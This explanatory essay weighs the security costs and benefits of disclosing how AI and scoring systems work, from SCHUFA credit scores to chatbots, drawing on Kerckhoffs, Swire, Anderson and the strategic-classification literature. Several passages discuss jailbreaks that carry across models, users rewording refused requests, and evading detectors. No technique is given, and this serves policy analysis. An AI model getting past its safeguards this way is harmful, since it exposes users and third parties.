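# Security Costs and Benefits of Disclosing How AI Systems Work, by Level of Access

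## Levels of disclosure and the three harms it may cause

Disclosing an AI system means telling people outside the organisation that runs it how its developers built it, what it does or how it works inside. Banks, tax offices, search engines and language model developers all face demands for disclosure from researchers, regulators and the people their systems judge. Operators commonly answer that disclosure would let applicants cheat the system, rivals copy it and criminals break it. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) found that governments and companies use the cheating argument in many settings but rarely spell out the costs and benefits behind it.

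Part of the trouble is that "disclose" can mean anything from publishing a paragraph on a website to releasing a model file that strangers can run on their own computers. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants, for example, could do either of these or something in between.

### One loan-scoring model, level by level

Suppose the bank has records of many past loans, with facts about each borrower and whether they repaid. A learning algorithm searches these records for a rule that connects the facts to repayment, reducing the rule's error step by step. The resulting rule is the trained model. A model can fit the loans it was trained on and still fail on new ones. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) describes a common precaution, which is to train on 80 percent of the records, test on the other 20 percent, and stop training when the error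 on the test records begins to rise.

In the simplest case the rule is a sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as the number of missed payments, and each w is a weight. Weights are the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The bank lends to anyone whose score is above a cut-off. A large language model is also trained, but on text instead of loan records, and it has billions of weights. Most outsiders use it through an application programming interface (API), which takes an input and returns an output while the weights stay on the operator's machines.

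| Level of disclosure | The bank's loan-scoring model | A general-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The applicant learns only "approved" or "refused" | The public may not know that the model exists |
| Process description | Where the loan records came from, who tested the model, who can overrule it | Broad sources of training text, safety tests before release, who approved the release |
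| Functional description | Purpose, inputs, decision factors (with or without their weights), error rates | Intended uses, known limits, rules on what the model should refuse, test scores |
| Explanation of one output | "Refused mainly because of two missed payments last year" | Which parts of a document most influenced an answer |
| Black-box access | Outsiders enter invented applicants and watch the score change | Ordinary use through a chat window or an API |
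| Audit access to internals | An examiner reads code and weights, reruns old applications and inspects the training records | An examiner studies the weights and the model's internal calculations, retrains it and reads internal test results |
| Public release of code and weights | Anyone can compute any score and look for the cheapest way to raise it | Anyone can run the model, retrain it and try to remove its safeguards |

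The rows run roughly from less disclosure to more, but the order is not strict. An explanation of one refusal can reveal a factor that the functional description left out, and a chatbot's users have black-box access from the first day, whatever the developer publishes about its process. There are also levels between queries and full internals, such as grey-box access, which adds some internal signals like the probabilities behind an output. De Laat points out that even when a developer discloses nothing, outsiders can test the system by watching its outputs, although the work is slow and yields limited information.

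A real credit score is an unusual case in this table because it is only a sum of points, and a functional description that includes those points comes close to disclosing the whole model. In March 2026 the German credit bureau SCHUFA introduced a score that, by its own description, adds up points for twelve criteria on a scale from 100 to 999, so that consumers can redo the sum and see the same number as the company they are dealing with. According to PwC Legal, a record free of payment disruptions earns 264 points, and the earlier method used about 250 data points. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) gives about 100 criteria instead. Cofone and Strandburg describe a more cautious practice among banks and credit bureaus, which name the factors but keep the exact weights secret.

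Publishing a model reveals only that model. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA runs other models alongside the published one, including, according to Hesse, a separate mortgage score. n-tv's *Bericht* (2026) called these scores invisible. SCHUFA rejected the charge of opacity, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), which also reported that companies can get additional credit data on request. A claim that a firm "discloses its algorithm" should therefore specify which algorithm.

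### Who receives it

The level of disclosure determines how much information is released. The audience that receives it is a separate choice, and de Laat insists that any call for transparency specify both.

The bank could let one auditor, bound to secrecy, read the code, the weights and the training records in a locked room. Or it could print one line on every application form saying that it refuses applicants who report a monthly income below €2,000. The auditor learns far more, but isn't seeking a loan or selling a rival score. The printed line reaches everyone with a reason to overstate their income and tells them what figure to report. It may well do the bank more harm than the full inspection if the bank takes applicants at their word, but it is nearly harmless if the bank checks payslips. The inspection also carries some risk, because a leaked model file cannot be recalled.

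De Laat began from the position that operators should disclose everything to everyone, but concluded that oversight bodies should get full transparency, the people affected should get an explanation of their own case, and the public should normally not get full disclosure. He also holds that transparency makes sense only if it covers data, model and use together, because flaws in the data pass into the model and from there into decisions. That seems right for an auditor who has to vouch for the system, but an applicant needs less. Someone refused because of a namesake's default needs to see one line of her own file, not the training set. Cofone and Strandburg are more convincing here in treating disclosure as divisible, because a bank can publish where its data came from, or which factors it uses, without publishing how those factors combine.

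German law now ties the level of disclosure partly to what the recipient has at stake. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside rulings in four cases about how fully SCHUFA must explain its scoring, and n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that the cases go back to Dresden for rehearing. According to Nicolas's summary of the decision in *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026), people can demand closer details of the calculation if a company's decision on a contract depends decisively on the score. Supervisors are another audience, since a bank generally needs its supervisor's approval before it switches to the new score, according to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, which said that about a quarter of former industry-score customers were already using it.

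### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

The philosopher Kathleen Creel's 2020 paper *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* instead divides transparency by what a person understands, into three kinds, none of which guarantees another. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and data.

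The loan model shows why the division is useful. The bank's rule may be sensible and its software may follow the rule correctly, but the refusal can still be wrong because the applicant's file contained a stranger's debt. Only knowledge of the run exposes that mistake. Creel's own example is the risk score that courts use to predict reoffending. Such scores often count prior arrests, and where police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the data introduce a bias that a reader of the algorithm or the code would miss.

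Creel's scheme fits some rows of the table reasonably well. A functional description that sets out the decision rule gives functional transparency, and a good explanation of one output gives it for that case. Audit access can provide all three forms of transparency. Process descriptions have no clear place in the scheme because they cover facts about an organisation, such as who tested a model and who approved it. Creel also expressly excludes concealment by companies and governments, since she is concerned with the opacity that skilled people face when they already have access to the system.

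The two schemes differ here because the table records what an operator hands over, while Creel's categories describe what the recipient can then understand. A company can release every weight of a neural network, a model built from many small connected calculating units, and barely increase functional transparency. Creel notes that in a smaller network, one can trace each unit's response to an image and predict the final label without seeing why the network got it right. This gap between disclosure and understanding affects benefits and harms unequally, because a person can run a stolen model without understanding it but usually needs to understand it to hold its maker to account.

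### Gaming, copying and attack

Operators tend to run three fears together. They involve different people, who need different knowledge.

| Harm | Who does it | What they need to know | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming: changing what a system measures about you to get a result you do not merit, without changing the quality it is trying to judge | A person or firm that the system judges | Which measured facts count, in which direction, and which of them they can afford to change | The operator, whose decisions get worse, and honest applicants |
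| Copying: obtaining a system or a close substitute without doing the work of developing it | A competitor | Detailed designs, a large stock of outputs, or the weights | The developer, and the public if firms then invest less |
| Attack: making a system fail, break its operator's rules or give up protected data | A hostile outsider | A weakness in the model or in its defences | Users, third parties, people whose data the system holds |

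Gaming is possible because systems use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the quality of interest. For example, a bank cannot observe whether an applicant will repay a loan, so it checks whether she has repaid loans before.

Suppose she learns that the score favours low debt and pays hers off only for that reason. Cofone and Strandburg discuss nearly this case and don't consider it gaming, because although her motive is strategic, she has probably become a safer borrower and learned from the disclosure how to manage money. They add that this holds only if high scores really track creditworthiness. The condition matters because employers also use credit reports to screen job candidates, and little evidence links credit status to job performance. A bad worker who clears her debts to pass that screen improves her credit report without getting better at her job. The same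 repayment can therefore be real improvement when she applies for a loan and gaming when she applies for a job. It is gaming on the loan application too if she borrows the money back the week after approval.

The definition depends heavily on the word "merit", and Cofone and Strandburg describe a case where it is difficult to apply. A court wants to detain people likely to commit violence, but its model predicts rearrest for any offence. A defendant who poses no danger of violence hides a drug addiction and gets a low score. She has deceived the model and received the outcome the policy intended for her. This is not gaming under the definition above, and Cofone and Strandburg consider it a socially useful correction of the model's error, though they grant that this view is controversial. Few operators would agree with it, which is a reason not to let operators alone decide what counts as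 gaming.

If a rival lender reads SCHUFA's twelve criteria, borrows the idea of a short additive score, and fits one to its own loan records, this is not copying as defined here, because the rival has done the work of building its own score. Collecting thousands of SCHUFA scores and training a model to reproduce them would be copying, because it skips that work. Losing customers to the rival's own score would still harm SCHUFA, and the prospect of such losses may discourage other firms from publishing. It is much less clear that the public would lose anything, since the market would have a second and possibly better score.

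Spamming can be both gaming and an attack. A spammer who rewrites an advertisement until it gets past an email filter is gaming the filter, because he has changed what it measures while the message remains spam. He is also attacking it, because he has defeated a defence at the expense of everyone who receives the message. The same overlap occurs wherever a system is meant to keep adversaries out, as with fraud detectors and airport screening. The case for secrecy is most plausible for these systems, because the people with the most to gain from disclosure are the people the system is looking for. Even so, it rarely justifies keeping the whole system secret. Cofone and Strandburg quote a 2014 account saying that the discussion site Reddit published all its code except the "vote fuzzing" component, which it withheld so that spambots could not wreck the site's ratings.

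De Laat's list of objections to transparency differs slightly from the table. His worries about gaming and competition match the first two rows, and much of his worry about private data belongs under attack. He also points out that publishing that a model uses race or religion as a warning sign can stigmatise a whole group even if nobody cheats, copies or breaks anything, a harm that fits none of the rows. His remaining objection is that even experts often cannot interpret machine-learned models, which is more a limit on the benefit of disclosure than a harm.

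### What openness is supposed to buy

The plainest benefit of disclosure is that it helps people find errors. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same calculation through two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not noticed. She also describes how Google researchers found a problem that an image-recognition network's correct labels alone would probably never have revealed. When they made the network generate pictures of dumbbells, the pictures came out with arms attached, which suggested that the training photographs had seldom shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

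People who can see the grounds of a decision can also contest it. Cofone and Strandburg imagine an employer whose software prefers tall candidates for stocking shelves. A short candidate who learns of this preference cannot change her height, but she can point out that the lower shelves need stocking too. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints about the new SCHUFA score from people whose rating had fallen although, they said, neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. One called the drop neither transparent nor justified. Published points do not settle such complaints, but they give people something specific to dispute.

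Disclosure also lets outsiders check developers' claims. A bank may truthfully say that its model ignores sex, yet the model may still disadvantage women because, as de Laat explains, other variables in the data can correlate with sex. Outsiders can better check for this if they have the model's error profile, which gives the rates at which it wrongly approves and wrongly refuses people, overall and for each group.

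Operators have the least reason to count follow-on research among the benefits of disclosure, since most of that benefit goes to others. The Google team could examine its network because it owned it. Outside researchers need either a public release or structured access, which lets them study a model through a controlled interface without receiving its weights. De Laat observes that open-source software companies have prospered even though rivals could read their code, but concedes that few firms have applied this lesson to machine learning.

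## Whether secrecy protects a system

Operators who refuse disclosure usually assume that people who do not know how a system works will find it harder to cheat, copy or break. Cryptographers have distrusted this assumption since the nineteenth century, and writers on AI policy now repeat their objection as the slogan that there is no "security through obscurity". The argument is a good one for ciphers, but some of its premises hold only partly for AI systems, and one mostly fails.

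### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. One is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. Another is that officers must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they like. Together these give Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay safe when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

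Kerckhoffs's reason was that too many officers would have to carry the tables, code books and devices that a secret system needs. Even if they were all honest, the enemy might capture a code book in any engagement where one of them fought. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard had stolen the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. Kerckhoffs wanted the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He also published a way to break the most common ciphers that switch alphabets within a message, and defended publishing it by arguing that France's enemies could all too easily exploit the weakness.

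The principle is a rule for designers, who should assume that the enemy has the design, and it obliges nobody to publish. The modern case for openness adds an idea from open-source software, which is that many outside readers will find flaws that the makers missed. The whole argument then runs:

1. Opponents will learn the design whether or not its owner publishes it.
2. If the design is open, outsiders will find flaws in it and defenders will fix them.
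3. Safety can rest on a small secret, such as a key, that the owner can easily replace.

So keeping a design secret adds little protection, and the owner loses the help of outsiders. This conclusion holds only if every premise is true. For example, an owner does gain from hiding a design if opponents cannot learn it, and scrutiny mostly helps attackers if nobody fixes the flaws it reveals.

### What opponents can learn by trying

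In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) tries to explain why computer experts distrust secrecy while soldiers say that "loose lips sink ships". He sorts disclosures into four cases by how much each one reveals that attackers would not otherwise have seen, and how much it helps defenders, either by teaching them a fix or by alerting more of them to the problem.

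| Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Swire's name for the case | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Open Source | Where a lender's training records came from |
| High | Low | Military/Intelligence | The signals that a bank's fraud detector looks for |
| High | High | Information Sharing | A newly found trick that defeats several chatbots' safeguards |
| Low | Low | Public Domain | A textbook account of how language models learn |

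Whether secrecy protects a system depends heavily on how often an attacker can try. In an earlier paper, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire gives the example of a military base, which nobody expects to reveal its booby traps. Such hidden defences work best against a first attack. They work much less well for firewalls, encryption and mass-market software, because hackers can easily probe these repeatedly and learn from each attempt.

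A chatbot resembles the firewall because any user can reword a refused request in seconds. A loan applicant can't test a lender's system as easily, since each application takes effort and reveals only one decision. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that the results of decision-making systems go to many separate people, and that often only the operator can evaluate them together, which makes it very hard for outsiders to reconstruct the rule. The premise that opponents learn the design anyway is therefore much less likely to hold for a lender than for a chatbot developer, but it still can, because people can pool what they see. Cofone and Strandburg cite Uber drivers who organised in online communities to game the company's system, after which Uber kept changing it to close the loopholes.

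Secrecy strict enough to stop cheats also prevents honest people from discovering a system's errors. An applicant who sees only her own refusal cannot tell that the bank has wrongly refused hundreds of others like her.

Owners may also fail to notice when a secret is out. After Swire announced his paper on a security mailing list, Dave Aitel of the security firm Immunity objected to its claim that cybersecurity and physical security do not differ in principle. He said that people know when someone has stolen their chair but may not know whether someone hacked them today. An operator that relies on a hidden design could keep relying on it long after attackers have a copy.

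### Whether finding a flaw leads to fixing it

Swire says open-source advocates assume that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of defences, and spreads good defences to third parties. He thinks one or more of these assumptions often fails in practice, so secrecy is useful more often than the advocates admit. The value of disclosure depends heavily on how the defenders are organised. An army knows who its defenders are and can order them to adopt a fix, so it gains little from public disclosure. Disclosure helps more when a system has many independent users and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or make them install a fix.

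The design of a chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers is exposed to constant probing, as a firewall's is, but the developer can change it for everyone at once, as a general can change a battle plan. Telling the developer about a flaw may therefore achieve most of what telling the public would. This no longer holds if the developer has released the weights, because each person running a copy has to hear of the flaw and act on it.

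Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), argued that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He started from a model of software reliability in which testers find common bugs early and rare ones late. After t hours of testing and repair, the remaining bugs make a large program fail at a rate of roughly

failure rate ≈ K / t

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Ten times as much testing leaves a tenth of the failures.

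Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the defenders did their testing with the code and only the attackers have to work without it, attackers succeed λ times less often, and the rate falls to K/(λt). But if the defenders also tested without the code, their t hours achieved only as much as t/λ hours would have done. They left more bugs behind, and the two handicaps cancel:

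(1/λ) × K / (t/λ) = K / t

Anderson knew that vendors begin testing with access to the code, but he expected this to make little difference because testing soon passes from a few dozen paid testers to tens of thousands of outside users who don't have the code. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson (2005) reported that some readers took his theorem as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. The theorem holds only if there are enough bugs for statistics to work, testing is random, and defenders remove the bugs they find.

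By this formula, secrecy protects a loan model fairly well. Refused applicants usually cannot tell whether the refusal was a mistake, so the bank's own staff, who have full access, do nearly all the testing. This is the K/(λt) case, in which hiding the design slows attackers without hindering defenders. The result depends on the bank testing and repairing its model, and outsiders cannot check that it does so while everything stays secret.

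The theorem also fits language models poorly for a reason Anderson raised about software. Suppose a system has a million bugs, each surfacing about once in a billion hours. Some bug will surface about every 1,000 hours, and an attacker needs only one. A defender who tests for a million hours will remove about a thousand bugs, so the chance that the defender has already removed the one the attacker finds is about one in a thousand. Chatbots probably fit this picture better than most software, because people can phrase a forbidden request in practically endless ways. With these numbers, the defender's testing hardly matters, so anything that makes bugs harder to find improves security on balance.

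Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) raise the strongest doubts about repair in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They wrote after OpenAI had held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of this decision drew on ideas from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. The team behind Grover, a model designed to write fake news, released its code, arguing that defenders have to know the attack.

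Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the same thing themselves or lack the skill to use it, so publication mainly helps those who can apply a result but could not have found it. Defenders gain if the knowledge is new to them, an effective remedy exists, and the remedy is practical to distribute. Disclosing a software flaw usually helps defenders, because a patch often takes only weeks to write, closes the hole completely and installs itself over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, which locksmiths called irresponsible. He said there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys.

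Much AI misuse exploits weaknesses that, like those of the locks, are hard to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices might need to listen in on ordinary calls, and it would sometimes flag genuine voices. Attackers can also learn to evade a detector. When the Grover team filtered articles generated by Grover through its own detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the team retrained the detector on many of them.

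From this, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in "a significant fraction of cases". They add that the defenders are often large technology companies, which are the most likely to have found the insight anyway. This conclusion depends on their choice to consider only deliberate misuse and set aside scientific and economic benefits. They also reject the argument that someone else will soon publish the same result, because they want researchers to ask what rule the whole field should follow. That is reasonable for a field setting its norms, but it can make a single paper look more dangerous than it is, since withholding the paper protects little if another group soon publishes the same result.

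Their pessimism also applies to research that gives people a new capability. Publishing a list of the factors in a loan score doesn't give anyone a new tool, and the bank can correct a bad rule for all its customers at once. Most of their arguments against publishing a voice-cloning method therefore don't apply to publishing a functional description of a lending system.

### What could serve as the key

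Kerckhoffs trusted the key less than his followers do. He thought being able to change the key was essential, but called this a deceptive advantage that an army would be wrong to count on during a long campaign. If the enemy had worked out a key, they could read every later message that used it.

An AI model has no equivalent of a key. Its operator keeps the weights secret, but they are much harder to replace than a key, which can be swapped for any other random one. Replacing the weights means training again, and a new model trained on the same data will probably share many of the old one's faults. Even SCHUFA's short score would be hard to replace. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch to a new score, so the bureau could hardly issue new points each time somebody learned to exploit the old ones.

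Passwords and encryption keys protect a stored model from theft, and its owner can change them in minutes. They don't stop a customer from overstating her income or a user from getting a chatbot to break its rules, because both people use the system through its normal interface.

Some operators could publish their rules and still keep outcomes unpredictable by leaving part of the decision to chance. New York City assigns pupils to schools using priority rules and random numbers. According to Cofone and Strandburg, officials justify withholding the process from parents partly on the grounds that parents would game it. If the city draws the numbers after families have submitted their choices, a parent who knows every rule still cannot predict the draw, and there will be a new draw the next year. A tax office could likewise publish its criteria and choose some of its audits at random. Randomness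 protects only the part of the decision left to chance, so if the published rules favour families from a certain district, some parents will still move there.

### The California report's analogy

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, takes a firmer position than Swire or Shevlane and Dafoe. It says that computer security "strongly suggests" that security through obscurity "will not work for AI". It supports this claim only by analogy with computer security, which Shevlane and Dafoe had warned against five years earlier.

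Their recommendations are more careful than the slogan. They argue that developers can publish general facts about a model's risks, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. They say details of a specific vulnerability should go first to those who can fix it and later to everyone else. But this advance notice requires keeping the details secret from the public, which would be pointless if obscurity did not protect people for a while.

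The analogy holds reasonably well for the ordinary software around a model and for faults that a developer can correct on its own servers. It fits less well for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues note that a jailbreak for one language model often works on many others. A developer that keeps one secret therefore leaves its competitors' users exposed, which favours sharing. But publishing a jailbreak may expose several models on the same day, while each developer still has to work out its own fix. This is Swire's information-sharing case, and the developer should tell other developers before it tells the public.

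Outside scrutiny is also less available than the analogy implies. Bommasani and colleagues report that AI companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so researchers who probe a model risk a ban or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour like the protection that outside cybersecurity testers have. Because criminals ignore terms of service, a more open design will attract their full scrutiny, but it will get only part of the friendly scrutiny it could until honest testers have that protection.

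Bommasani and colleagues make a better argument, which does not draw on computer security. They argue that AI companies' practices are still so immature that the companies could be more open without giving up any security. This is plausible for much of what a process description contains, and anyone can check it item by item.

### Operators with their own reasons for secrecy

Operators may also want secrecy for reasons that have little to do with security. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a later paper on the same question as Swire's, treats competition as a separate motive. A firm may hide its methods from rivals, or publish a standard to attract customers, regardless of how this affects its security.

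Cofone and Strandburg expect such mixed motives to lead operators in general to exaggerate both the danger of gaming and the importance of trade secrets. Disclosure exposes an operator to lawsuits, embarrassment and competition, while most of the benefits go to other people. Cofone and Strandburg describe operators as agents of the public in the economist's sense, meaning that they act on the public's behalf but the public cannot easily see how well they do it. This is obvious for a tax office, and the argument extends to banks, employers and landlords because the law gives them duties to the public, such as the duty not to discriminate.

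Secrecy also hides poor work. A released defendant who commits another crime makes news, while a harmless person held in jail usually does not. Officials may therefore prefer a risk score that wrongly rates many harmless people as dangerous so that fewer dangerous people are released, and outsiders can't tell if the score's design and results are secret.

Anderson's experience with software vendors fits this account. They preferred to keep quiet about bugs and shipped repairs only when forced to, for example by television publicity, perhaps because a repair would undermine earlier claims of absolute protection. His team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. These are one expert's recollections about software, but they show firms using silence to delay repairs.

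In a preprint of *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), Cofone and Strandburg conclude that claims about gaming and trade secrecy should be "rebuttable rather than dispositive". They accept that an operator may be sincere and that its warnings should be heard, but its word alone would not settle the matter, and suspicious patterns in its error rates would count against it.

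A conflict of interest is a reason to ask for evidence of the danger, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. A bank that fears publishing its error rates has a motive to exaggerate the risk of fraud, but it may also face real fraudsters. Asking for evidence also requires someone competent to judge it. Cofone and Strandburg assume that disclosure to the public or to an oversight body will lead to accountability, and they acknowledge that ensuring this is a complex problem of its own.

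Operators can reasonably reply that they often know the threat better than their critics do. A bank's fraud team sees attempted frauds every day and knows which tricks nearly worked, while a law professor or a legislator sees almost none. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour more openness, credit developers with distinctive expertise about their own models. Operators may also be unable to prove their point in public, because describing a trick would teach it to others. Under a rule that puts the burden of proof on operators, they could have to choose between losing the argument and helping fraudsters.

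A confidential hearing removes most of that difficulty, because the bank can show its evidence to a supervisor who is bound to secrecy. The bank's expertise also has limits. A fraud team knows about the attacks it caught, and Aitel's point about unnoticed intrusions applies to the rest. The team has no special knowledge of what honest applicants lose when they cannot contest a refusal, and that loss should be considered too. Supervisors should therefore give considerable weight to the bank's account of the threat, but much less to its opinion that the threat outweighs everything else. If the bank wants to withhold its income threshold, for instance, it should be able to tell the supervisor who would exploit the figure, why they could not find it by applying a few times, and why checking payslips would not stop them.

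## Gaming: when knowing the rule lets people cheat it

A bank that keeps its income threshold secret expects that some applicants, if they knew the threshold, would find a way to meet it without becoming more likely to repay. A supervisor can test much of this prediction before the bank publishes anything, because knowing a rule helps people cheat it only if several conditions hold at once.

### What gaming requires

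Cofone and Strandburg hold that a disclosure cannot seriously add to harmful gaming unless four prerequisites hold:

1. The system relies on an imperfect proxy, so that a person can score well on the proxy while lacking the quality behind it.
2. The disclosure concerns features that the people being judged can change.
3. Changing those features is worth the cost, including the cost of anything else they must change at the same time.
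4. The change raises their score without making them more deserving.

If any of the four conditions is missing, Cofone and Strandburg would discount the operator's request for secrecy. Even if all four hold, they would not grant it automatically, since the benefits of disclosure may outweigh the losses from gaming, or the operator may be able to switch to a better proxy. They imagine a software company that screens job applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines, which anyone can buy. If the company instead looks at grades in software engineering courses and confirms them with the university, applicants have to learn the subject to do well, so the company gains by announcing its criterion.

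Because of the second prerequisite, the gaming argument does not apply to some of the most useful disclosures. A prisoner who learns that a parole board's software predicts rearrest, not violence, can do little to game it, since he would still need to know which facts about him raise the prediction. The disclosure is useful because it lets the public debate whether rearrest is the right thing to predict.

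Third, changing behavior to avoid detection may hurt the cheat more than it appears. Suppose police software flags airline passengers who pay cash for tickets at the last minute. A drug courier could book two weeks ahead with a credit card, but cash leaves fewer traces, and booking late may suit the way the drugs are supplied. Giving up both advantages could hurt the smugglers more than the occasional search.

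Credit scores, search rankings and New York's school lottery meet the prerequisites to very different degrees.

| Prerequisite | Credit score | Search ranking | New York's school lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect proxy | Yes, since past repayment only roughly predicts future repayment | Yes, since links to a page only roughly indicate its quality | Not the random number, which measures nothing; perhaps some priority rules |
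| Changeable feature | This month's card balance, but not last year's missed payment | Yes, since a site owner can create links | Not the random number; an address, if it gives priority |
| Worth the cost | Sometimes | Often | Seldom for moving house, more often for a false address |
| No gain in merit | Depends on the change | Yes, if the links come from empty pages | Yes, for a false address |

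Operators make the gaming argument most often about credit scoring, where it is fairly weak. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale (2014), quoted by Cofone and Strandburg, found too little evidence to support it and pointed out that credit signals cost far more to fabricate than links do. The data also usually come from lenders, so a consumer would have to break into a lender's database to falsify them. Cofone and Strandburg add that Canadian banks have had open criteria for mortgage risk since 2008, and say that nobody games them because income, employment and liquid assets "cannot be gamed". That claim is too strong, because a borrower could get away with overstating her income on a form if the bank didn't check it. Cofone and Strandburg also give no figures on mortgage fraud.

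By contrast, a site can rise in search rankings without improving if it uses a link farm, which is a network of pages that exist only to link to other pages. People already know that links count, so the danger is in disclosing more detail, such as how much each kind of link counts and what makes the search engine ignore one.

People can also pay specialists to do this kind of gaming for them. Search engine optimisers help clients rank higher, some by improving the clients' pages and some by tricks such as link farms. Such specialists weaken Cofone and Strandburg's argument that a model with many interacting features is hard to game because a person would have to understand the formula and change several things together. A specialist can work out the combination once and sell it to many clients, none of whom has to understand it. An operator assessing the third prerequisite should therefore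 consider what gaming would cost a specialist's client, which may be much less than it would cost someone working alone.

The gaming argument that Cofone and Strandburg report from New York school officials is far too broad. A parent cannot change her child's random number. If she knew it was a bad one, she might apply to less popular schools, but that is planning and deceives nobody. If a priority rule favours one district, giving a false address could meet all four prerequisites for gaming. The city can deal with that by checking addresses, and hiding how the random numbers work does not protect against false ones.

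### The standard model and its price

An operator can use the prerequisites to decide whether to worry about gaming, but not to work out how to set a rule that people will try to game. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the model that most later work on this problem uses. Its opening example is a school that learns that the number of books in a home predicts a child's success. If the school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could buy enough books to fill an attic and leave them unread.

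The model is a game with two moves. The operator goes first and publishes a rule f, which approves or refuses. A person with features x then presents features x′, chosen to maximise

benefit of the decision f(x′) − cost of moving from x to x′

The operator wants its decisions to match what people deserved at x, before they moved. Nothing they do can change what they deserve, so every move is pure gaming. The operator knows how burdensome each move is, so it can predict how people will respond to any rule and choose one accordingly.

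Take a lender whose applicants deserve a loan if their true score is 600 or more. Approval is worth 1 to each of them, and each faked point costs 0.02. Nobody will pay more than approval is worth, so people will fake at most 1/0.02 = 50 points. (Hardt and colleagues count approval as +1 and refusal as −1, which makes approval worth 2, and they assume that a person who would only break even stays put. Here she moves, which keeps the numbers round.)

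| True score | Public cut-off of 600 | Public cut-off of 650 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 550 | Refused | Refused |
| 550 to 599 | Fakes up to 50 points and gets an undeserved loan | Refused, because 650 is too expensive to reach |
| 600 to 649 | Approved at no cost | Approved after faking 1 to 50 points, at a cost of 0.02 to 1 |
| 650 or more | Approved at no cost | Approved at no cost |

Raising the cut-off to 650 makes every decision correct again, even though the rule is public and everyone who can profitably cheat does so. An applicant with a true score of 599 would need 51 points, which cost 1.02, so she gives up.

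The losses fall on qualified borrowers. Someone with a true score of 625 deserves the loan but must now fake 25 points, which uses up half of what the loan is worth to her. For someone at 600, faking enough points to be approved uses up all of it. The lender's error rate does not include these losses. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli et al., 2019) studies this trade-off and calls what qualified people lose a social burden.

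Finding the right rule for real data is harder than adding 50 to a cut-off. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method that comes close to the best possible accuracy when costs are "separable", meaning roughly that each set of features has a cost and changing from one set to another costs the difference. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. They tested the method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of what spammers would lose by changing each attribute. It beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming and with errors in the estimated costs. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to local optima,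 which are rules that no small adjustment can improve, and shows that finding even one is probably intractable.

### When cheating costs some people more

The repair worked because every applicant paid the same amount per point. Suppose instead that half the applicants pay 0.04 per point, perhaps because they have no relative who can lend them money to clear a credit card for a month. Those applicants will fake at most 25 points.

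At a cut-off of 650, the lender now refuses people in this group with true scores from 600 to 624, who deserve loans. If it lowers the cut-off to 625, it judges this group correctly but approves people in the other group with true scores from 575 to 599. Only separate cut-offs, 625 for this group and 650 for the other, would judge both correctly. But the lender would have to know who can fake their scores more easily, and if the groups differ by race or sex, the law may forbid treating them differently.

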